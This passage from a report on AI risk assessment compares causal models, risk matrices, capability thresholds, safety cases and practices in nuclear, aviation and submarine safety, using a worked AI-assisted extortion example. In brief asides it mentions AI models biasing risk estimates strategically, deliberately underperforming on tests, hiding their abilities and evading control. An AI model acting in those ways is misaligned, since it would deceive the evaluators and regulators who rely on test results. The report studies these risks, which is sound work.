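The hospital could discover that change by measuring the pharmacists' performance again. A shared cause that weakens both safeguards can be harder to detect. In the next table, a tenth of the orders arrive on busy shifts, when tired pharmacists check less carefully and ward staff override more alarms.

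| | Busy shifts | Quiet shifts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist misses the error | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Alarm doesn't stop it | 53% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Both fail | 17% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5%, but the checks fail together 1.8% of the time. The true rate is about 18 overdoses in a million, nearly four times the tree's estimate. Someone who tested each check separately would find nothing wrong with either average.

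Nuclear analysts made far larger errors of this kind. Bartel describes a 1960s contractor that estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at as low as 10⁻¹⁶, or one accident in 700,000 times the age of the universe. The regulator attributed much of the error to accidents in which several things fail for the same reason.

Rasmussen's team tried to allow for such accidents when estimating the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the reactor. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts, so if the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If all three fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 10⁻⁹. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher,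 and no evidence favoured either kind of average.

Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. The extortion example multiplied four factors to get an expected loss of $118.8 million a year. Suppose each one could be too high or too low by a multiple of three, with lognormal errors that make the two equally likely. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty grows, on a log scale, with the square root of the number of factors, whereas fully correlated errors don't cancel at all.

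| Errors in the four factors | Uncertainty in the product | Range for the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3^√4 = 9 times either way | $13 million to $1.1 billion |
| Fully correlated | 3⁴ = 81 times either way | $1.5 million to $9.6 billion |

An AI model's abilities at the different steps leading to harm are likely to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so an expert who underestimates the model at one step may underestimate it at all of them.

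Analysts can add the links between factors to the model, but they then have to estimate each link. Five factors have 10 possible links between pairs, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that the new figures may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose, and SaferAI has mostly treated its factors as independent for this reason. An easier option is to calculate the result twice, once with independent errors and once with strongly correlated ones, and publish both. Lewis and colleagues similarly preferred bounds to a single figure when data are poor, provided that the bounds are credible, and they considered 10⁻¹² for the control rods too absurd to be a credible bound.

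### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Lewis and colleagues accepted that no set of trees can be complete, so they asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to risk. In the three years after the reactor study, nobody had found a new accident sequence that doubled the total risk, but some of the reviewers had a "nagging uncertainty" that one would turn up. The group also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the study claimed.

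An assumption can also remove a scenario from a model. Rasmussen's team treated tsunamis as a negligible risk because designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. In 2011, a tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The study covered only American plants, so the accident doesn't contradict its predictions, but it shows how much such an estimate can depend on whether designers expect large enough waves.

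For AI, Jackson and colleagues find no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has better catalogues of attacks than other fields. They suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds. A lower bound can still show that a risk is too high. If a regulator will tolerate $100 million of expected losses a year and the modelled scenarios already come to $150 million, including the missing ones can only raise the total. If the modelled scenarios come to $50 million, the regulator can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, because the missing ones could push the total over the limit. Concluding that the risk is too high also requires that analysts haven't overestimated the expected losses from the scenarios they did include.

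### Attackers and defenders who respond

Most AI risk models describe one attack against fixed defences. Real attackers switch methods when one stops working, and they attack more often when attacks are profitable. In the extortion example, if the higher profits attract twice as many groups, the expected loss rises from $118.8 million to $237.6 million. If companies then improve their defences and the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 3% to 1%, the expected loss falls to $79.2 million. All three figures come from the same formula, and nothing in the static model shows which one to use.

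Analysts could give each month its own variables, as with the hospital's feedback loop, or simulate many attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but demanding. The alternative is to keep the model simple and revise it often. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

This objection is strongest against forecasts several years ahead. Over a few months, defences may change little, so a static model could be a fair approximation.

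### Benchmarks, experts and incident records

A benchmark tests an AI model under controlled conditions, but estimating risk requires knowing what people achieve with it against real targets. SaferAI says that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its risk modelling. In its model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the estimated damage depends much more on an AI model's BountyBench score than on its Cybench score, so the choice of benchmark greatly affects the estimate.

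Analysts can reduce the gap by designing tests for a particular scenario. Jackson and colleagues point to the "cyber ranges" of Britain's AI Security Institute, which are closer to real attacks. For the rest, analysts rely on experts, which Jackson and colleagues see as partly a way to make up for inadequate tests.

Experts' probabilities are opinions, but Lewis and colleagues thought they still had value. They compared these probabilities to racetrack odds, which match the results closely over the long run because the people who set them have seen many races. The group worried most about estimates for events nobody has experienced, such as the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. By that standard, an expert's estimate of how often employees open malicious emails deserves some trust, and much more than an estimate of how often an AI model would escape human control.

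Simulated experts cost less than human experts, but they introduce circularity because one AI model helps estimate the danger from others much like it. Jackson and colleagues fear that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. They also cite research in which AI-generated estimates differed between models and favoured well-documented subjects. Human experts disagree with one another too, so agreement between human and simulated experts would not show that either group is right.

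Incident records could correct some of these errors, but databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out how well they would have done without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure AI's contribution.

With evidence this weak, a figure such as $118.8 million is far too precise. More detail may not help, because each extra step needs data that nobody has. A range of "$10 million to $1 billion" fits the evidence better and can still support some decisions. A safeguard that halves attackers' chance of success halves the expected loss wherever the true figure lies in that range, so it is better than one that cuts the chance by a tenth. But halving the loss could save anywhere from $5 million to $500 million a year,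 so the estimate can't show whether a safeguard that costs $20 million a year is worth buying.

### Is it better to ask about the outcome directly?

SaferAI asks experts about many small steps and multiplies the answers. A critic of its cyber models has suggested instead describing the AI model to experts in detail and asking how much damage it will do in a year. The experts can then take into account everything they know, including how companies and governments would react. The critic also argues that if experts agree on the small steps but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that multiplying the steps in a structure the analysts chose hides this disagreement.

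SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on elicitation supports splitting broad questions into narrower ones. Two experts answering a broad question may also have different attacks in mind without knowing it. And a single total doesn't show which step contributes most to the risk, one of the main things a defender wants to know. The researchers concede, however, that errors in combining the steps could cancel out the gain from better answers to each one. They haven't tested the two approaches against each other.

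The critic seems right that being easy to answer is a poor reason to prefer a question. But estimating each step and asking for the total directly can check each other, and SaferAI would like to use both. Suppose the steps multiply to $118.8 million and the same experts, asked directly, say $400 million. The experts may be thinking of an attack that the model leaves out, or they may be exaggerating. Either way, the analysts learn where to ask more questions, which they could not learn from one figure.

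### What 22 experts agreed on

Jackson and colleagues invited 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modelling and AI governance to a workshop on these problems. They combined the discussion with literature reviews and their own analysis. Several of them developed the methods under discussion, and they report "broad agreement" or "emerging consensus" without counting votes. Their account is therefore better evidence of what people in the field think than of whether those people are right.

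| Subject | Where participants largely agreed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Model structure | The field will need several models, because different decisions call for different ones | Which type of model suits which risk, how much detail to include, and how to combine results that disagree |
| Evidence | Benchmarks should fit a particular scenario | Whether superforecasters or simulated experts can replace specialists |
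| Validation | The usual tools need outcome data that don't exist for catastrophes | What standard of proof is both achievable and good enough |
| Upkeep | New evidence should trigger an update, not just a date in the calendar | How often to update, and who should do the work and have access to the data |

Validation is the most serious open question. A company can use a rough model to decide which safeguard to test next, because little is lost if the model is wrong, but a regulator who uses the same model to allow a release needs much stronger evidence. Jackson and colleagues therefore argue that a model's quality depends on its purpose, and that setting limits on risk may call for deliberately cautious assumptions.

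### What would validate an AI risk model?

**Backtesting** means comparing a model's predictions with what happened. Nuclear analysts did this early. *WASH-1400* (1981) compares the reactor study's predictions with the record of operating plants. An AI analyst could build a model of phishing from data up to 2024, predict the losses for 2025, and compare the prediction with the actual losses. Phishing is common enough for such a test to be informative, although sources differ widely on how much damage attacks do.

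Backtesting is nearly useless for rare disasters. If one model puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 5%, the chance of a decade without one is about 90% under the first and 60% under the second. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate only slightly, and by then the AI systems being assessed would be long out of date.

Analysts can still test parts of the risk model in two ways, though neither can reveal a missing scenario. Suppose experts estimate that an AI model raises beginners' chance of breaking into a network from 10% to 12%, and a trial with real beginners finds 20%. The analysts can correct that step and ask whether the experts made the same mistake elsewhere. They can also vary each estimate to see how much the total changes. If the number of criminal groups hardly affects the decision, an error in that number doesn't matter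 much.

If separate teams model the same scenario, one might find a route to harm that the other overlooked. Suppose one model estimates a yearly loss of $60 million and the other $300 million, but both find that better login security would prevent more of the loss than staff training would. A company could act on that ranking even if it doubted the totals. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such agreement may matter more for decisions than accurate totals. The teams would need different experts and data, however, because their models could otherwise agree by sharing the same mistake.

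Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those with better records. Nobody can weight models of AI catastrophes this way, because none has a record. An unweighted average would depend on which teams happened to take part.

Analysts can keep **recorded assumptions** even without a track record. For each number, they write down where it came from, how confident they are in it and what would make them change it. The hospital's entry for the pharmacists might read: "5% missed, from planted errors in March; repeat if the workload rises or the assistant is updated." A developer might list the release of a more capable model or a new kind of attack as a reason to revise an estimate. Such a list can't show that an estimate was right when it was made, but it gives an outside reviewer specific claims to dispute, which Lewis and colleagues could seldom find in the reactor study.

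## What does each approach tell someone who must decide?

Whoever has to act on an assessment usually sees only its output, such as a rating or a yearly loss. In the example of criminals extorting companies, AI raised the criminals' expected takings from $40 million to $118.8 million a year. Suppose a developer must decide whether to release the AI model those criminals would use, and six teams each assess the risk with a different instrument.

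### One risk, six outputs

| Instrument | Output |
|---|---|
| The MIT taxonomy | The risk belongs under "malicious actors and misuse" |
| A risk matrix with a loss band of $10 million to $1 billion | The same cell with AI as without it |
| California's definition of catastrophic risk | Not met, because no single attack costs anywhere near $1 billion |
| A capability threshold set at fully automated attacks | Not crossed |
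| A safety case based on the model's inability to automate an attack | The claim holds |
| A causal pathway model | $78.8 million of added loss a year |

All six outputs are correct. The AI model helps people choose victims and write to them, but it can't run an attack by itself, so the threshold and the safety case are correct on the question they address. Still, a manager who saw only the first five rows could not tell that losses had nearly tripled.

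The safety case could have been better with a different main claim. The evidence supports the claim that the model can't automate attacks, but it wouldn't be sufficient for the claim that the model is safe enough to release, because a reviewer could point out that the model makes human attackers more successful.

The causal model also lets the developer compare remedies.

| Change | Expected loss in a year | Saving |
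|---|---|---|
| None | $118.8 million | – |
| Each group makes half as many attempts | $59.4 million | $59.4 million |
| The chance of success returns to 2%, as before AI | $79.2 million | $39.6 million |

Halving the attempts looks like the better choice because it is the larger change. It cuts attempts from 15 to 7.5 per group, below the 10 that groups made without AI, whereas restoring the old success rate only cancels AI's effect. Because the model multiplies its factors, halving the chance of success would also leave $59.4 million. The choice therefore depends on which change is achievable and what it costs. If halving attempts costs $50 million and restoring the old success rate costs $5 million, the first saves about $1.20 for each dollar spent and the second about $7.90. Neither remedy would change the rating on the matrix.

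The example suits the causal model because several small increases multiply into a large one. A matrix with a dividing line at $100 million would have shown a higher rating, and the AI model might have crossed a threshold set at "significant help to criminals". The figure of $78.8 million is also much less certain than it looks. Murray and colleagues still see an advantage in committing to numbers. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't move, they know they have something to review, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to prove wrong.

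How much the uncertainty matters depends on who is deciding. SaferAI's researchers intend their cyber models for security teams choosing safeguards, evaluators designing benchmarks, developers considering a release and policymakers setting limits. A security team can work from a ranking of safeguards, but a policymaker who wants to enforce a limit needs the estimate of total risk, which is the least reliable part of the output.

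### A danger that nobody modelled

Suppose the developer's next AI model can hide malicious code in a software update that thousands of companies install automatically. The analysts had assumed that criminals attack one company at a time, and none of the benchmark tasks they used involves software updates, so their estimate of the yearly loss hardly changes.

A broad capability threshold might work better here. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can carry out a serious attack without human help, and testers discover the new ability, the developer has to act before anyone has worked out who would use it or against whom. The safety case would fail at the same time, because its claim would be false. The matrix would not help until someone identified the risk and listed it.

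This protection has gaps too, because a threshold covers only certain kinds of ability, and testers have to find the ability first. Two abilities may also be dangerous together even if each is below its own threshold. Murray and colleagues say one benefit of risk models is that they can represent such combinations, since one attack can use both an AI model's skill at deceiving employees and its skill at writing code. But if an AI model deliberately does badly on tests, both thresholds and risk models will start from false information.

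Once the testers have found the new ability, the analysts can add a scenario for it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that criminals corrupt an update, and that 5,000 companies would then lose $1.1 million each. The total loss would be $5.5 billion, so the scenario adds $55 million to the expected annual loss. That is less than AI adds through ordinary extortion, but the $5.5 billion would be lost all at once.

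Touzet and colleagues describe measures that banks use for this kind of loss. If a bank's one-day "value at risk" is $1 million at 95%, it has a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. Since this doesn't show how bad the other 5% of days would be, banks also calculate the average loss on those days. For the corrupted update, the 95% figure for a year would be zero, because nothing happens in 99 years out of 100. The average over the worst 5% of years would be $1.1 billion. Someone deciding whether to release the model ought to see that average.

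### Inputs, outputs and errors

| Approach | Inputs | Output | Effort | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Published risks and past incidents | Categories to check | Low, since the list already exists | Broad, but only kinds of risk that somebody has described | Counting one danger several times |
| Risk matrix | Judgements of likelihood and severity | A rating | As little as an hour's workshop | Any risk on the organisation's list | Ranking a smaller risk above a larger one |
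| Legal duty | The evidence that the law requires | A documented decision | Depends on the law | The systems and harms that the law names | Overlooking serious harm outside the legal definition |
| Capability threshold | Tests of an AI model's abilities | Crossed or not crossed | Repeated testing, sometimes with human trials | One kind of ability, whatever the route to harm | Ignoring how many people will use or misuse the model |
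| Safety case | Tests, experiments and sometimes risk models | An argument for a claim | Six months for Anthropic's first on misalignment | The stated claim and use | Favouring evidence that the system is safe |
| STPA | Knowledge of who controls what, and with what feedback | Unsafe actions and reasons for them | Needs people who know the whole system | Feedback and interactions, if there is a controller | Drawing the wrong control structure |
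| Causal pathway model with numbers | Scenarios, data, test scores and expert estimates | Probabilities and losses, with ranges | Up to a month of part-time work for one cyber scenario | Only the scenarios in the model | Missing a scenario, or a cause that several steps share |

Assessors can reuse some of the work from one row in another. The test scores that show whether an AI model has crossed a threshold can also go into a risk model. According to Murray and colleagues, a risk model can in turn show testers where another evaluation would reduce the uncertainty most. In the extortion example, a developer that is fairly sure of the number of groups but can only guess the chance of success would learn more from a trial with human attackers than from another survey of criminal forums.

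Missing scenarios make a causal model's total too low, and people preparing a safety case tend to overlook danger, so both errors understate the risk. A threshold can lead to too much caution or too little. It may trigger expensive safeguards for a model that only a few vetted laboratories use, or none for a slightly weaker model that anyone can download.

### How do other industries combine fixed rules with probabilities?

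Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five use probabilistic analysis alongside fixed requirements that a system must meet however unlikely the danger is.

Nuclear regulators require operators to analyse a limited set of severe but credible accidents, known as **design-basis accidents**. One is a sudden break in the reactor's cooling system. The operator must assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time, and show that emergency cooling would still prevent damage to the core. The plant passes or fails against fixed criteria, such as a maximum fuel temperature. Engineers call this deterministic safety analysis, and its result does not depend on how probable the accident is.

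Operators also assess thousands of other sequences probabilistically. They estimate how often the core would be damaged, then how often radioactive material would escape, and what would happen to people and the environment nearby. The analysts try to be realistic, whereas in a deterministic analysis they are deliberately pessimistic. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that operators in the United States must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and that the risk of a large release is below 1 in a million.

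Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. The emergency cooling has to work even if analysts have badly underestimated the chance of a pipe break. But a short list of major accidents leaves out combinations of small faults and human mistakes, like those at Three Mile Island. The probabilistic models are better at finding these combinations.

Aviation also combines fixed requirements with limits on probability. An airliner must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US also sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single aircraft. If the world's airliners flew 100 million hours a year, the limit would allow about one such failure a decade. A manufacturer can test the climb by flying with one engine shut down, but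 engineers have to calculate the rate of catastrophic failure from the failure rates of smaller parts, because nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours.

Aviation safety used to rely more on fixed rules. Between the late 1990s and the 2010s, the industry came to accept that complying with design rules didn't prevent accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interacted badly. Manufacturers must now also look for hazards themselves and manage the risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization's guidance for this work includes a risk matrix, so even an industry with a limit of one in a billion uses coarse ratings for some purposes.

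The US Navy's **SUBSAFE** programme relies far more on fixed requirements. It aims to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. However good the work on a submarine was, the Navy will not certify it without "objective quality evidence", meaning statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that somebody can verify. A record of tests on a batch of steel would qualify, but a calculation that the hull has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking would not, because nobody can verify it. The programme also separates responsibility for design, materials and construction so that people can check each independently.

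SUBSAFE still uses causal models. Engineers draw fault trees and event trees to find the routes to a disaster, then have to show that the submarine can withstand each one, without estimating how likely it is. Submarine engineers do estimate likelihoods for new technology that has no record yet. For example, Touzet and colleagues cite a study that estimated the likelihood of lithium-ion battery fires to help improve the design.

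Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to include fixed requirements as well. They argue that the probability of some harms "must be zero", and that developers should have to prove it. None of these industries achieves that. A fixed requirement can protect only against the events it covers. The take-off rule covers the loss of one engine but not of all of them, and the tsunami at Fukushima was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for.

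Touzet and colleagues also concede that nobody can yet give such proofs for advanced AI. A general-purpose model can do too many things for anyone to draw up a stable list of design-basis accidents, a model may find a way around a rule, and developers can't test directly for a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. They expect the need for such systems to be greatest at about the point when risk modelling gets weaker because the most capable models have saturated the benchmarks or are hiding their abilities.

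SUBSAFE suggests a more modest requirement that developers could meet now. They can verify many facts about a model's safeguards, even though they can't verify everything the model might do. For example, a rule could require a company to produce a weekly log of where its classifiers run, checked against a full list of the ways people can reach the model. That rule would probably have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers much sooner. The log would not show how well the classifiers worked, but testers can investigate that separately.

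### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies normally define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to prove that their products meet it. AI risk management instead relied mainly on companies governing themselves. That was before the AI Act's duties for developers took effect, but the EU's Code of Practice still lets providers write their own acceptance criteria.

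A government can set its tolerance for risk without using a number. British nuclear operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can refuse a further safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under such a rule, the developer in the extortion example would probably have to pay $70 million to halve the number of attempts, even though this would save only $59.4 million a year. It could refuse if the measure cost $2 billion. The regulator has to judge each case between those extremes, which takes time and skilled staff.

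*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes grouping AI systems by the harm they are expected to cause. Each tier would have safeguards or other responses known in advance. The memo doesn't set limits for the tiers, so the figures below are invented for the extortion example.

| Tier | Added loss in a year | Response |
|---|---|---|
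| Acceptable | Under $10 million | Release and monitor |
| Risky | $10–50 million | Release with extra safeguards |
| Dangerous | $50–200 million | Reduce the risk before release |
| Unacceptable | Over $200 million | Don't release |

The AI model's added loss of $78.8 million puts it in the "dangerous" tier. Restoring the old success rate would reduce the added loss to $39.2 million, and halving the number of attempts would reduce it to $19.4 million. Either change would move the model into the "risky" tier.

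Caputo and colleagues add a safety buffer so that an error in the estimate doesn't put a dangerous system in a lower tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is worse and where the harm is more serious. If a regulator added a buffer by cutting the limit from $50 million to $25 million, halving the attempts would be the only one of the two remedies to meet it. But an estimate built from four uncertain factors could easily be nine times too low. A buffer large enough to cover that error would reduce the limit to about $5.6 million, and neither remedy would come close to meeting it. With evidence this poor, the regulator has to choose between a buffer too small to cover such errors and a limit that few useful models could meet.

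Caputo and colleagues recommend tiers based on scenarios for risks that nobody can quantify. The highest tier would be the full disaster, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. They recommend tiers based on capability only as a last resort, where even scenarios don't work. Most companies use capability tiers for nearly everything, so following their advice would reverse current practice.

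The memo also considers who should choose the safeguards. Under a "risk budget", the company could pick the cheapest combination that reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and outside auditors could check the result. Alternatively, the regulator could require particular safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights, regardless of cost. A risk budget encourages companies to find cheaper safeguards, but it works only if someone can measure how much each one reduces the risk. While those measurements are poor, the case for fixed requirements is stronger.

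Limiting the risk from each company wouldn't control the total risk. If criminals can switch between five equally good AI models, withdrawing one would hardly reduce extortion, and each developer could truthfully report that its model adds almost no risk. Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all the companies together. They want assessments standardised so that governments can see the total risk and how much each system contributes to it.

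The memo argues that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable. Companies know the technology best, but they compete with one another, and the pressure to cut corners is greatest for the most advanced models. The memo is less convincing on benefits. It accepts that they matter but would leave them out of the tiers until people can measure them better. Behrens and Özcan found that governments in the other industries weigh a technology's advantages when they set the limit. A limit that ignored benefits would treat a model that helps doctors the same as one that writes jokes if both added the same risk.

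British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached much the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), which concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, and the first is that acceptable harm and risk thresholds have not been defined.

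Even if Parliament set a limit, several of the other gaps would make it hard to enforce. The government has no legal power to examine a model before release or to halt its deployment, and developers don't have to report incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation. If it judged a model too dangerous and the developer disagreed, nothing would guarantee that anyone acted. Most leading developers are in the United States and China. A British limit could keep a product off the British market, but it couldn't stop a criminal abroad from downloading an open-weight model and using it against British companies.

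Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript that the committee's chair posted on 30 November, contains the prime minister's first public account of four principles for AI. They are that humans should stay in control, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should verify safety, and AI should be a force for good. The principles respond to some of the committee's concerns, especially those about verification and reporting, but none specifies how much risk is acceptable.

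Burnham also told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. An analyst could treat this as evidence that attempts are rising, though part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognising AI. The figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or what they cost. A government that wanted to limit the yearly loss from AI-assisted crime would also have to start collecting that information.
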